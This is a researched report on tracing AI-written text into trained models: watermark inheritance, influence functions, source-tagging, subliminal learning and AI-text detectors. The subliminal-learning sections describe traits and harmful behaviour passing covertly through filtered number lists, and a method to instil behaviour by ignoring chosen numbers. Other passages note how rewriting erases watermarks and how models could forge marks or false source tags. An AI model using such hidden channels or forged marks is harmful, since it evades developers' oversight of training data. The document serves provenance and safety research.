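Xu and colleagues trained 100 student models on watermarked solutions to mathematics problems and 100 on unwatermarked ones. In the most realistic version, the student belonged to a different model family from the proxy, and the tester saw only the student's outputs and did not have the exact training texts. At a threshold that flagged none of the students trained on unwatermarked solutions, the test detected 55 per cent of those trained on watermarked ones, compared with 24 per cent for a green-list watermark. With only 100 students in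 the unwatermarked group, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 3 per cent. The tester's texts were new solutions to the same problems, a closer match to the training data than an investigator could normally expect.

The mark reduced the quality of the teacher's answers. The teacher solved about 67 per cent of the problems at this strength and about 80 per cent at a weaker setting. Xu and colleagues suggest that an owner might mark only the answers to requests that look like attempts to copy the model. Some of a rival's training data would then be unmarked, and in the researchers' tests the trace weakened as the marked share fell.

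### What weakens the trace

The strength of the evidence depends on how strongly the student model absorbs its training text, as well as on how much of that text is watermarked. In Sander and colleagues' 2024 experiments with only watermarked text, the *p*-value was about 10⁻²¹ after one pass through the data and 10⁻³⁵ after four. It was 10⁻³² when training changed the whole model, but a weaker 10⁻¹¹ when it changed only a small set of added parameters, a common way to save computing.

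The teacher's owner can influence the result by choosing how many preceding tokens the watermark uses. In a test on 30,000 tokens of the student's answers, the green-list scheme gave these results:

| Preceding tokens in each window | *p*-value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 2 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 4 | 0.04 |

The marks were about equally easy to detect in the training texts. Those with shorter windows left a stronger trace in the student because short windows recur more often, which gives the student more chances to learn the favoured word. A developer that picks its watermark solely to detect AI-written documents may therefore choose one that leaves little trace in a student.

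A test in the wrong language or on the wrong subject can also miss the trace, because it contains few of the windows that appeared in the student's training data. For a student trained on marked English text, the *p*-value was below 10⁻⁵⁰ with English prompts but about 0.01 for one other language. An investigator who doesn't know what the training data contained can test several languages and combine the results.

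Rewriting the text before training breaks the pairs of window and word that the trace depends on. If a second model summarises the risk note and a developer trains on the summary, the student may learn the note's claims but not the original mark. Sander and colleagues mention that rephrasing might weaken the trace, but they did not measure its effect.

If a student learns from several marked teachers with different keys, the other teachers' text counts as unmarked in each key's test. With ten teachers in equal shares, each would supply 10 per cent of the data, the lowest share at which the hardest test in the 2024 study reached 10⁻⁵. This is an inference from how keys work, not a measurement, and the actual result might be worse if the teachers' marks favour different words after the same window. Further training on unmarked text generally weakens a trace but does not necessarily remove it.

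### From one generation of models to the next

If a student model inherits a watermark and a third model trains on the student's output, the third model may inherit it too. The clearest evidence comes from image models. Kociszewski, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2026) tested an image watermark called *SERUM* by training two other models on marked pictures from a version of Stable Diffusion. They then ran a detector, set to flag 1 per cent of unmarked pictures, on the new models' own output. When the models were fully retrained, it found the original mark in 77 per cent of pictures from one and 97 per cent from the other. When training changed only a small set of parameters added to the first of these models, the figure was 52 per cent.

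*BitMark* (2025), which describes a watermark for a different type of image generator, also reports that models trained on marked pictures produce marked pictures. Other image marks don't carry over to the trained model. Some image generators first convert each training picture into a sequence of codes, and *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models* (2025) found that this conversion removed three of the marks it tested.

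*Watermark Degradation Across Model Iterations* (2026), a study from the German research centre CISPA, tracked watermarks through several rounds of training in which each new model learned from pictures generated by the previous one. One watermark remained easy to detect even when watermarked pictures made up only 1 per cent of the training data. Others degraded severely and eventually disappeared. The study combined weak signals from many pictures, so an individual picture might not test positive.

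The text experiments in the 2024 study, *TextSeal* and *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* each covered a single generation of students, so they are not comparable with the CISPA study. A rough calculation shows why a text mark might fade quickly. Suppose that half the vocabulary is green, the teacher's text is 70 per cent green, and each new model retains a tenth of the previous model's excess (an invented fraction):

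| Text from | Green tokens | Tokens needed for a z-score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 70% | about 160 |
| Student | 52% | about 16,000 |
| Student's student | 50.2% | about 1.6 million |

Detecting the watermark takes 100 times as much text at each step if each student model retains a tenth of its teacher's excess, but only four times as much if it retains half. The number of steps over which the watermark remains detectable therefore depends heavily on how faithfully each student copies it.

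### When a student writes marked text

An inherited watermark makes the ordinary watermark test less reliable as evidence of authorship. Suppose a rival company trains a student model on large amounts of the original model's watermarked text, and the student later writes a report. If the report tests positive because its words match the watermark key, the original model's developer may wrongly conclude that its own model wrote it.

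For ordinary watermarked text, one short document from a student would rarely cause this mistake. In the 2024 test with two-token windows, the *p*-value of 10⁻¹⁰ over 30,000 tokens corresponds to a z-score of about 6.4. If the score grows with the square root of the length, a 400-token report would score about 0.7, which is indistinguishable from chance. With one-token windows, it would score about 1.6. Both estimates are probably too high for normal writing, because the test used only tokens that were likely to be linked to the marked training data.

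The risk rises when someone tests many texts together, because a website with hundreds of articles from the same student could give a clear positive even though no single article does. Some students may also carry a much stronger mark. According to Sander and colleagues, Chenchen Gu and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model can learn to produce a watermark by itself if trained to. Someone could use such a model to make another company appear responsible for a text.

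Misattribution is already a practical possibility for images. In the experiment by Kociszewski and colleagues, most pictures from the two fully retrained models tested positive when checked individually. Anyone who treated the watermark as proof of authorship would have attributed those pictures to a model that did not make them.

A developer filtering a crawl may not mind the difference, since it may also want to leave out a student model's text. The difference matters to a supplier trying to establish which company's model wrote a damaging note. The text alone could not settle that question, but a lineage record of the model call could.

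### A link to a key

The null hypothesis of the *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* test is that the student's output is independent of the key. A positive result is evidence against this hypothesis, but it does not identify any particular marked text. Xu and colleagues state that they test whether the student trained on any marked data, not on specific examples. If the successor tests positive, the risk note may have been in its training data, but so may millions of other texts marked with the same key.

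A developer could give each customer a separate key, so that a positive result would link the trained model to text written for one customer. Each key would then mark a smaller share of any training set, which would make the trace harder to find. Every extra key would also add a chance of a false match, as with a separate key for each output.

The result also doesn't show how the text reached the student. The rival may have queried the teacher in breach of the teacher's terms of use, or its crawler may have collected watermarked pages that the teacher's customers had published. Sander and colleagues mention another possibility, that people paid to write training examples used a chatbot. A student might also inherit the watermark from another student without training directly on the teacher's text.

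The trace is also separate from whatever else the student learned. In the *TextSeal* experiment, training on unmarked solutions raised the student's mathematics score by 11 points, and training on SynthID-Text solutions raised it by 10.7. Both students learned from the teacher, but only the SynthID-Text solutions carried a mark that the test could find. A negative result therefore does not rule out that a teacher influenced a student. The student may even pick up traits that are not visible in the text.

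If the successor later describes the supplier as short of cash, a positive test would not show that it learned this from the risk note. The model could have learned the claim from an unmarked credit report and its preference for "spring" from thousands of unrelated pages.

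## From training data to behaviour: what attribution can and cannot show

Even if the developer's records prove that the successor was trained on the risk note, which a watermark test leaves open, they don't prove that the note changed the successor's output about the supplier.

### Training again without the note

The exact test is the same counterfactual comparison as for the refused contract, but with training runs instead of reruns. The developer trains the successor again with everything the same except the note, then compares the two models' behaviour. Let *f* be the behaviour of interest, such as the probability that the model calls the supplier high risk.

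Two training runs on identical data usually produce slightly different models, because developers start from random parameter values and shuffle the documents. The developer therefore has to average *f* over several runs of each kind.

Even one training run is expensive. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter per token. A fairly small model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore needs 7.2 × 10²³ calculations. A processor that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ per second would take 500,000 hours, which would cost $1 million at $2 an hour.

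Separating the note's effect from chance takes many runs. Suppose that *f* varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and that the note raises it by 1 point. (These figures are invented, and a single note's effect would probably be smaller.) To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the developer would need to train about 400 models with the note and 400 without it, at a total cost of about $800 million.

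Some versions of this test take less computation, but they measure slightly different things. The developer could remove all of the manufacturer's AI-written notes at once, which would probably have a larger effect, but the result would apply to the whole collection. If the note entered only during fine-tuning, the developer could repeat just that stage from a saved copy of the model. The developer could also retrain a smaller model, though the note may affect it differently. In every version, the developer must also remove copies of the note, because redundant documents can hide an effect, as they can in an agent's context.

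### Estimating the effect from gradients

Influence functions are a way to estimate the result of retraining without doing it. Koh and Liang brought them from statistics to modern machine learning in 2017. The standard estimate of what happens when a document *z* is left out is

Δf ≈ (1/n) · ∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z, θ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Δf | The estimated change in the behaviour *f* |
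| n | The number of training documents |
| θ | The finished model's parameters |
| ℓ(z, θ) | The loss on *z*, which measures how badly the model predicts the document's words |
| ∇ℓ(z, θ) | The gradient of that loss: a list showing how it changes as each parameter rises slightly |
| ∇f(θ)ᵀ | The same kind of list for the behaviour, written as a row so that it can multiply what follows |
| H⁻¹ | The inverse of the Hessian, a table of how quickly the gradient of the average training loss changes as the parameters move |

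A one-parameter model illustrates the formula. It predicts a supplier's next delivery delay from five past delays of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 20 days. With the loss ½(θ − delay)², training sets θ to the average, which is 8 days. If the developer leaves out the 20-day delay and retrains, the prediction falls to 5 days, an exact change of −3. In the formula, ∇*f* and *H* are both 1, and the gradient of the loss on the 20-day delay is 8 − 20 = −12, so the estimated change is −12/5, or −2.4. With 5,000 past delays, the estimated and exact changes would be almost equal.

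The calculation is much harder for language models because the Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters. For an 8-billion-parameter model, that is 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The simplest method leaves the Hessian out. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), which describes language tutors for African languages, multiplies the gradient of the loss on a training example by the gradient of the loss on a test example. A positive product means that training on the first example should improve the model's predictions of the second. Most training examples in that project had positive scores, so a positive score for the risk note would not single it out.

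The formula also assumes that the training loss has one lowest point and that training has reached it. These assumptions hold for the delivery example but not for neural networks. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which uses influence functions to study how models learn grammar, therefore interprets a score as the trained model's response to giving a sentence slightly more weight, not as a direct prediction of how the model would change if retrained without that sentence.

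### Checking the estimates against real retraining

The usual check is the *linear datamodelling score*. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) applies it to GPT-2, a small model from 2019, as follows:

1. Take 100 random subsets of the training text, each containing half of it.
2. Obtain a model trained on each subset and measure its loss on a test passage.
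3. Predict the order of those losses by adding up the estimated influence of the documents in each subset.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and measured orders, and average it over many test passages.

A score of 1 means the estimates rank every subset correctly, and 0 means they do no better than chance. Adding up the documents' influences assumes that their effects are independent. This assumption fails when two documents make the same claim and either is enough to produce the behaviour. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) makes the same linear assumption for both the classical method and its own.

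Even a high score would be weak evidence about the risk note, because the subsets differ by thousands of passages and estimates can order them well while still being wrong about any one document. Retraining a hundred copies is affordable for GPT-2 but not for a model that costs $1 million to train once, so good results on GPT-2 don't show how accurate the estimates are for large models. The same 2026 paper also reports retraining GPT-2 to test its ranking of the most influential passages, but those runs start from the published model and make three passes through a small dataset, so they repeat only a short later stage of training.

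For large models, researchers usually judge whether the highest-scoring documents seem relevant. *Under the Influence* (2026) reports that evaluations on the original training data of large models haven't explicitly verified that these documents have the properties that matter for the behaviour. It cites earlier findings that the scores mostly follow surface structure and are poor at recovering facts. If that holds for the successor, a note written in the same template about a different supplier might score higher than a credit report about the right one. An influence score is therefore most useful for choosing which documents to include in a retraining test.

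### Shared wording

OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the published training data of the institute's OLMo models for passages that appear word for word in a model's answer. It doesn't estimate how those passages affected the answer. If the successor writes that the supplier "may run short of cash by spring", such a search could find the risk note within seconds.

The match would show that the successor could have learned the phrase from the note, but not that its answer depends on the note, because the successor might write the same words after training only on other pages. The search can also miss a paraphrase, and an answer of just "yes" would match nearly every document in the training set.

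### A model trained to name its sources

Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, prepare for the question during training:

1. The developer gives each dataset a tag, which is a new token in the model's vocabulary.
2. Each training example appears in two versions. One is the ordinary question and answer. The other begins with a debug marker and ends with the dataset's tag.
3. The model trains on both versions. The total loss is the ordinary loss plus β times the loss on the tagged version, where β sets how much the tagging counts.
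4. Later, the developer puts the debug marker in front of a question, and the model adds a tag to its answer. Without the marker, it gives the answer alone.

The team tested this on two models with 8 billion parameters, trained on five datasets that included medical questions, facts about invented authors and questions on hazardous knowledge. For comparison, the team gave the same task to methods that examine only the finished answers. The figures are averages over the five datasets.

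| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (matches words with the training text) | 58.0% | 57.2% |
| ROUGE-L (finds the longest shared sequence of words) | 94.4% | 94.2% |
| Sentence-BERT (compares meanings) | 90.9% | 91.7% |
| Separate classifier with 1 billion parameters | 98.0% | 98.6% |
| DebugLM | 95.9% | 95.7% |

The classifier was slightly more accurate than DebugLM, although it took no part in producing the answers. Its success suggests that an answer's subject and style are enough to identify the dataset, and DebugLM might be relying on them too. The test questions were also held out from training, so a tag counted as correct if it named the dataset the question came from. Nobody retrained the model without a dataset to see whether the answer changed.

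Mo and colleagues argue that the tags reflect more than style. They turned two of the datasets into multiple-choice questions, so that each answer was a single letter. DebugLM still named the right dataset most of the time, while the accuracy of text-matching methods fell to almost zero on one of the datasets. But DebugLM could also use the question, and a question about an invented author identifies its dataset whatever the answer is.

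Another of their tests strengthens this concern. They trained the models on facts from pairs of sources, with a tag for each source, and asked questions that needed both sources. A trace counted as successful if both correct tags appeared somewhere in ten attempts, and DebugLM succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time. Yet the models answered only 30 and 21 per cent of these questions correctly, so they could usually produce the correct tags even for questions they got wrong.

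DebugLM's accuracy also varied. With Llama, it named the right dataset for 85 per cent of the questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. With Qwen, its accuracy was 92 per cent for the invented authors. The method can't be added to a finished model. Mo and colleagues tested up to 199 tags for one dataset and leave open whether the method would work with millions of overlapping sources. They warn that someone could train a model to give false tags.

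For the supplier, DebugLM could plausibly report at most a category such as "manufacturers' web pages". It could report "written by an AI model" only if the developer already knew which pages to tag that way.

### A preference hidden in numbers

The methods described so far look for a connection between a document's content and the model's behaviour. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described a case with no such connection, which they called *subliminal learning*. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered the lists to remove any obvious reference to this preference, then fine-tuned a student model on them. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often answered "owl".

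EFE's *Los modelos de IA pasan "subliminalmente" rasgos no deseados*, a Spanish news agency's 2026 article on the study, reports that the student named the owl more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for a student whose teacher had no favourite animal. The team found clear increases for ten animals and trees. Students also picked up harmful behaviour from badly behaved teachers, even after the team had removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666. The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student came from the same base model, such as GPT-4.1.

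Capabilities can pass between models in a similar way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in words with 97.6 per cent accuracy and then had it answer unrelated questions. A student with the same base model counted letters more accurately after training on those answers, though it remained far below the teacher. A student with a different base model did not improve, scoring 9.8 per cent before the training and 9.5 per cent after. Direct training raised this second student's score to 80.9 per cent, so it was able to learn the skill.

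### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues give a mathematical argument for the same-model condition. As Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarise it in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, a student that starts from the teacher's original parameters and learns to imitate its outputs will, under suitable conditions, move in a direction aligned with the teacher.

A model with only two parameters, *p* and *q*, shows the idea. Suppose the teacher's tendency to name owls is *p* + 2*q* and its tendency to write a certain number is 3*p* + *q*. Training the teacher to name owls more often moves the parameters in the direction that raises the owl tendency fastest, so *p* rises by 1 and *q* by 2. This raises the owl tendency by 5 and, as a side effect, the number tendency by 5 as well.

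The student starts with the same parameters and learns only to match the number. The most direct way to do this is to raise *p* by 1.5 and *q* by 0.5. This also raises the student's owl tendency by 2.5, half of the teacher's gain, although its training data contained no mention of owls.

In general, let **a** be the list of owl coefficients, here (1, 2), and **n** the list of number coefficients, here (3, 1). Then

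student's gain = (a·n)² / (n·n)

The dot means multiplying the lists item by item and adding up the results. Because the numerator is a square, the gain can't be negative. A student from a different model has its own coefficients, **a′** and **n′**, and its gain is (a·n)(a′·n′) / (n′·n′). The two factors in the numerator can have opposite signs, so its preference for owls may just as well decrease.

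The argument is exact only for small changes and for a student that sees the teacher's precise output probabilities. The experiments used many training steps and numbers sampled from the teacher, so the argument shows why the trait can pass to the student but doesn't predict how strongly.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked for this shared direction inside real models. A *steering vector* is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. The team found that the instruction to love an animal acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar one. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers used to train the student, almost none of the preference reached the student. Preferences for animals whose vectors had no effect on the model's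 answers, such as frogs and giraffes, didn't transfer either.

### Is it an artifact of low-rank training?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trace the effect to a shortcut in fine-tuning. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, leaves a model's original parameter tables unchanged and adds a small correction to each:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · B · A

*W*₀ is the original table, *B* and *A* are two narrow tables that training adjusts, α sets the size of the correction, and the rank *r* is the width of the narrow tables. For a table of 4,096 rows and columns, training with a rank of 8 adjusts about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

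The team trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The training examples included Qwen's default system prompt, which begins "You are Qwen". Before training, 8.9 per cent of the model's answers about favourite animals mentioned a wolf.

| Rank | Wolf answers with the same instruction | Wolf answers with no instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.4% |
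| 8 | 20.8% | 12.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% |
| 128 | 37.1% | 10.8% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 10.7% |

The effect was strongest at a middle rank and disappeared when the team adjusted all the model's parameters. It also depended heavily on the instruction. When the team switched off the correction only at the word "Qwen", most of the preference went away. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of particular settings. Blank and colleagues likewise found subliminal learning only with low-rank training.

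Two replies dispute the claim about full fine-tuning. In *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Feng (2026) reports the effect at every LoRA rank and under full fine-tuning, given the right learning rate and enough data. Tang and colleagues also found it when they fully fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a small open model, using the simplest training algorithm. Blank and colleagues had concluded that this algorithm couldn't produce the effect.

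These results show that low-rank training is evidently not necessary for the effect, so "artifact" is too strong a word. They don't refute the finding that the effect is fragile, and Feng, who emphasizes the right settings, partly agrees with it. It is also unclear how the dispute applies to Cloud and colleagues' strongest results, which came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Nief and colleagues point out that OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains its models.

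Tang and colleagues also tested the same-model condition. They counted how often a student's preference for the target animal was stronger than that of every comparison student, whose teachers had no such preference.

| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
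| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

All four results were statistically significant, so the effect can occur without a shared base model, but it is usually far weaker. Some of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models came after long training that made the students worse at ordinary language.

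A student model can learn from more than its teacher's text. In many commercial training methods, the teacher supplies its probabilities for each possible next word. Tang and colleagues had students write their own text and learn from the teacher's probabilities for it. The teacher's preference for an animal passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, although the text never referred to the animal.

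### What a record of authorship adds

An employee, a keyword filter or a search for shared wording would find nothing wrong with the owl teacher's numbers, but a lineage record that named the teacher would still connect them to the student. If the developer later discovered the teacher's preference, it could use the record to find every dataset the teacher had written and every model trained on any of them. Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, reports that this is why Cloud and colleagues want developers to examine where their training data comes from.

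The record would need to include the model's standing instruction, exact version and base model. The model's name alone would not be enough, because the owl teacher and its harmless counterpart were the same model with different instructions. The base model also helps the developer decide where to look first, because a successor fine-tuned from the same base as the note's author is at greater risk than one with new starting parameters.

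More sophisticated inspection can sometimes recover the trait. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn in the same proportions. In three Pythia models, the random numbers preserved 40 to 92 per cent of the effect, so much of the signal was in how often each number appeared. In OLMo models, they preserved only 5 to 36 per cent. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies a trait without the training data, from the changes that low-rank training made to the student's parameters, and cites earlier work that recovered a trait from the data. An investigator should also search for related traits, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student may acquire a trait similar to the teacher's instead of the same one.

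An authorship record can also miss the cause of a behaviour. In the preliminary note *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) used lists from an ordinary random-number generator, with no teacher model. They estimated how much each number would push a model towards naming an elephant as its favourite animal. They then trained a fresh copy on the same lists but had the training ignore some of the numbers that pushed against that answer. The model's reported favourite changed. An authorship record would list only the random-number generator, so the developer would also need a record of which numbers the training ignored and how they were chosen.

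The experiment also gives some support to influence estimates, since they were accurate enough to steer a model when added up over many thousands of numbers. It doesn't show that the estimate for any single number was right.

### Where a text came from and whether to keep it

Even with a perfect record of origin, a developer can't tell from that record whether the risk note and others like it make good training data. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, examined origin and suitability for training separately, using AI-written texts about financial risk. A classifier identified which of seven models had written a text with 98.7 per cent accuracy, but accuracy fell to 29.0 per cent after another model had rewritten the texts in the style of company filings.

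Armstrong then tested whether such a classifier helps to choose training data. In each of three rounds, a model with 3 billion parameters wrote 160 texts, a rule selected 80 of them, and the model trained on those 80. One rule kept the texts that the classifier could least confidently assign to a single known source. Another kept the texts that were most predictable to a separate model. A third chose at random.

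After each round, Armstrong measured the model's perplexity on 200 paragraphs written by people. Higher perplexity means worse predictions.

| Selection rule | Training sequences | Average rise in perplexity per round |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | 5 | 7.37 |
| Predictability | 5 | 7.54 |
| Random | 3 | 7.39 |

The model got worse at almost the same rate under all three rules, even though the origin and predictability rules shared only about 36 of their 80 chosen texts in each round. In the first round the predictability rule gave better results in all five sequences, but this advantage did not last.

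The experiment can't show that the rules are equally good. The 95 per cent interval for the difference between the origin and predictability rules runs from −0.79 to +1.27 points per round. Armstrong estimates that a study of this size would detect a true difference of 1 point only about 48 per cent of the time.

It also doesn't address whether to keep AI-written text at all, a choice many developers face. Every candidate text came from the model itself, so the origin rule was never used to choose between human-written and AI-written text. To find out whether the manufacturer's AI-written notes harm the successor, the developer would have to train models with and without them and compare the results on the tasks it cares about.

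## Text without a mark: detectors, population estimates and human rewriting

If the model that wrote the risk note used no watermark and the web page names no author, an investigator who finds a copy can examine only its wording. AI-text detectors search that wording for signs that a language model produced it. Even a correct result doesn't show which model wrote the note, or when. If a person restates the note or a program reduces it to a number, the original wording is lost too.

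### What detectors learn from

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) sorts public detectors into three families. Token-statistics detectors measure how predictable each word is to a language model, because AI text tends to be more predictable than human writing. Zero-shot detectors make subtler comparisons of the same kind without training on labelled examples. Binoculars, for example, compares how surprising a text is to one model with how surprising a second model's predictions are to that same model. Classifiers are trained on texts labelled "human" or "AI" and learn whatever patterns separate the two groups.

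All three approaches measure style, so they can misclassify a person's writing as machine-generated if their style is predictable. A watermark's developer can calculate the test's false-positive rate from the key, but a detector's developer has to measure it on human writing, and the result depends on whose writing they use.

Park and colleagues used 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers, each paired with a version that a professional editor had corrected. The manuscripts came from an editing company, Wordvice, which employs one of the researchers. For the texts written before ChatGPT, any flag was almost certainly a mistake. These are the results for five of the 13 detectors:

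| Detector | Family | Originals wrongly flagged | Edited versions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | Token statistics | 100% | 100% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Zero-shot | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| Binoculars | Zero-shot | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE | Classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| RADAR | Classifier | 88.3% | 86.4% |

A badly chosen default threshold could explain the 100 per cent rate, but not why the same human edits made Fast-DetectGPT more likely to flag the text and MAGE less likely. The low false positive rate for Binoculars is weak evidence that it works well, because the test contained no AI text and a detector that never flagged anything would have scored perfectly.

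Earlier research found a similar problem with student essays. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a 2023 study of seven detectors, one of which flagged nearly 98 per cent of English essays by Chinese students. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin reported that its own detector's false-positive rate differed significantly between native and non-native writers only in texts below its 300-word minimum. Even if Turnitin is right about its own product, a 60-word risk note is far below that minimum.

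### Short texts and shared authorship

Many detectors average a score over all the tokens in a text. Short texts have fewer tokens to average, so their scores vary more, and a threshold chosen for long texts can flag too many short ones. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, derive the effect. If a threshold gives a chosen false-positive rate at length *n*₀, and the average human score is the same at every length, the rate at length *n* is

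1 − Φ(z · √(n / n₀))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *z* is the number of standard deviations between the threshold and the human average. A false-positive rate of 1 per cent corresponds to a *z* of 2.33. If a developer sets the threshold using 200-token texts, *z* is effectively halved for a 50-token text, and the false-positive rate rises to 12 per cent.

Binoculars roughly followed the formula. With a threshold meant to flag 5 per cent of 200-token human texts, it flagged 29 per cent of 10-token ones. A simpler detector based on predictability flagged only 1 per cent, because its model rates short human passages as less predictable, but it also missed nearly all the short AI texts.

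Setting a separate threshold for each length kept the average false-positive rate at 5 per cent, but short passages still contained too little evidence for reliable detection. With these thresholds, Binoculars detected 11 per cent of AI passages at 10 tokens, 29 per cent at 100 and 59 per cent at 200. At those rates, it would probably miss a 60-word risk note written by AI. Janga and Zhan propose that a detector should decline to give a verdict at lengths where it detects too few AI passages. They tested three detectors, none of them a trained classifier, on text from two fairly small models.

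A commercial classifier, Pangram 4, did much better at avoiding false alarms on web pages. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran it on 20,100 pages collected before 2022, and it flagged two. But it missed 29 per cent of the AI texts in a non-English test set, and an open model from the same company missed 64 per cent. The researchers had set the open model's threshold to flag 1 per cent of human text in a standard test set, but on real pages from before 2022 it flagged 4.5 per cent of English pages and 28.5 per cent of pages that mixed English with another language.

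Shared authorship makes it unclear what a detector should report. Visokay and colleagues also tested detectors on 258 texts that people had written with a language model, which had typically produced about three-quarters of the words. The open Pangram model flagged 94 per cent of these texts and Binoculars 34 per cent. Pangram's result is more useful to an investigator who wants to know whether a model helped, but neither result shows whether a person wrote any of the text.

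Companies often publish how often their detectors catch AI text, but not how often they wrongly flag other text. LinkedIn says its classifiers correctly flagged generic AI content about 94 per cent of the time in early tests, but PYMNTS's *Tech's Big Push to Make AI Content Traceable* notes that it published no false-positive rate. Without that rate, the 94 per cent figure is hard to interpret, because a detector that flagged every post would score 100 per cent on the same measure.

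A person accused of using AI because a detector flagged their text has little evidence to check. A plagiarism checker can show the passage that someone copied, but an AI detector normally returns only a label and a score. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and Visokay and colleagues knew of no conclusive finding when they wrote.

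### Estimating the share without judging any text

A developer may only need to know roughly how much of a collection is AI text. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, introduced a way to estimate this from word frequencies without classifying any document. They treat the collection as a mixture

(1 − α) · P + α · Q

where *P* describes human writing, *Q* describes AI writing and α is the AI share.

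One word is enough to show the calculation. Suppose "meticulous" appears in 1 of every 1,000 human sentences, 21 of every 1,000 AI sentences and 3 of every 1,000 sentences in the collection (invented figures). Then

3 = (1 − α) · 1 + α · 21, so α = 2/20 = 10%

In a collection of 100,000 sentences, chance alone would make this estimate uncertain by less than 2 percentage points either way. Yet it says almost nothing about any one sentence:

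| | Contain "meticulous" | Do not contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Human sentences | 90 | 89,910 |
| AI sentences | 210 | 9,790 |

Someone who attributed every sentence containing the word to a model would be wrong 30 per cent of the time and would still miss 98 per cent of the AI sentences. The estimate for the collection works because it uses only the total of 300 and doesn't require knowing which 210 sentences came from a model.

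Liang and colleagues used all non-technical adjectives. For each sentence *x*, they calculated its probability under human writing, *P*(*x*), by multiplying the human frequencies of the adjectives it contains and the probabilities that the others are absent. They did the same for AI writing, then chose the α that maximises

Σ log[(1 − α) · P(x) + α · Q(x)]

They applied the method to peer reviews for AI conferences. They estimated *P* from reviews written before ChatGPT, and *Q* from reviews that a language model wrote for the same kind of papers under the conferences' instructions. On test mixtures with a known share of AI text, the estimates were off by less than 2.4 percentage points. For reviews written after ChatGPT's release, the estimates ranged from 6.5 to 16.9 per cent of sentences, depending on the conference. Asking ChatGPT to correct grammar barely changed the estimate, but having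 it expand a reviewer's outline raised it, so α includes text whose ideas came from a person.

The method also assumes that human vocabulary stays the same. If people had started to use "meticulous" in 2 of every 1,000 sentences, the AI share of the same collection would be only 1/19, or about 5 per cent. An analyst using the old human frequency would report about twice the true share.

### How much of the web and of science

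Another approach is to run a detector on every document and correct the total for its known errors:

flagged share = detection rate × AI share + false-positive rate × human share

If a detector flags 25 per cent of English pages, catches 72 per cent of AI text and wrongly flags 4.5 per cent of human text, the AI share is (25 − 4.5) / (72 − 4.5), or about 30 per cent. The result depends heavily on the detection rate, which for the open Pangram model ranged from 66 to 100 per cent across English test sets. In this example, a detection rate of 66 per cent would give an AI share of 33 per cent, and a rate of 100 per cent would give 21 per cent.

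Visokay and colleagues applied this correction with separate error rates for different kinds of page. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and estimated false positives from pages collected before 2022. In August 2026, about 24 per cent of pages contained text that AI had generated or edited. The share was 29.5 per cent on .com sites and about 6 per cent on .gov and .edu sites.

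Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) also used Common Crawl and the open Pangram model. It found strong signs of AI in about 10 per cent of English-language pages in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026), whereas Visokay and colleagues put the share of English-only pages at 33 per cent a month later. Pew didn't correct for AI pages that the detector missed, but that can explain only part of the gap. Even if the detector caught only 72 per cent of them, with no false positives, the corrected figure would be about 14 per cent. Pew may also have required stronger evidence before counting a page, and the two samples differed.

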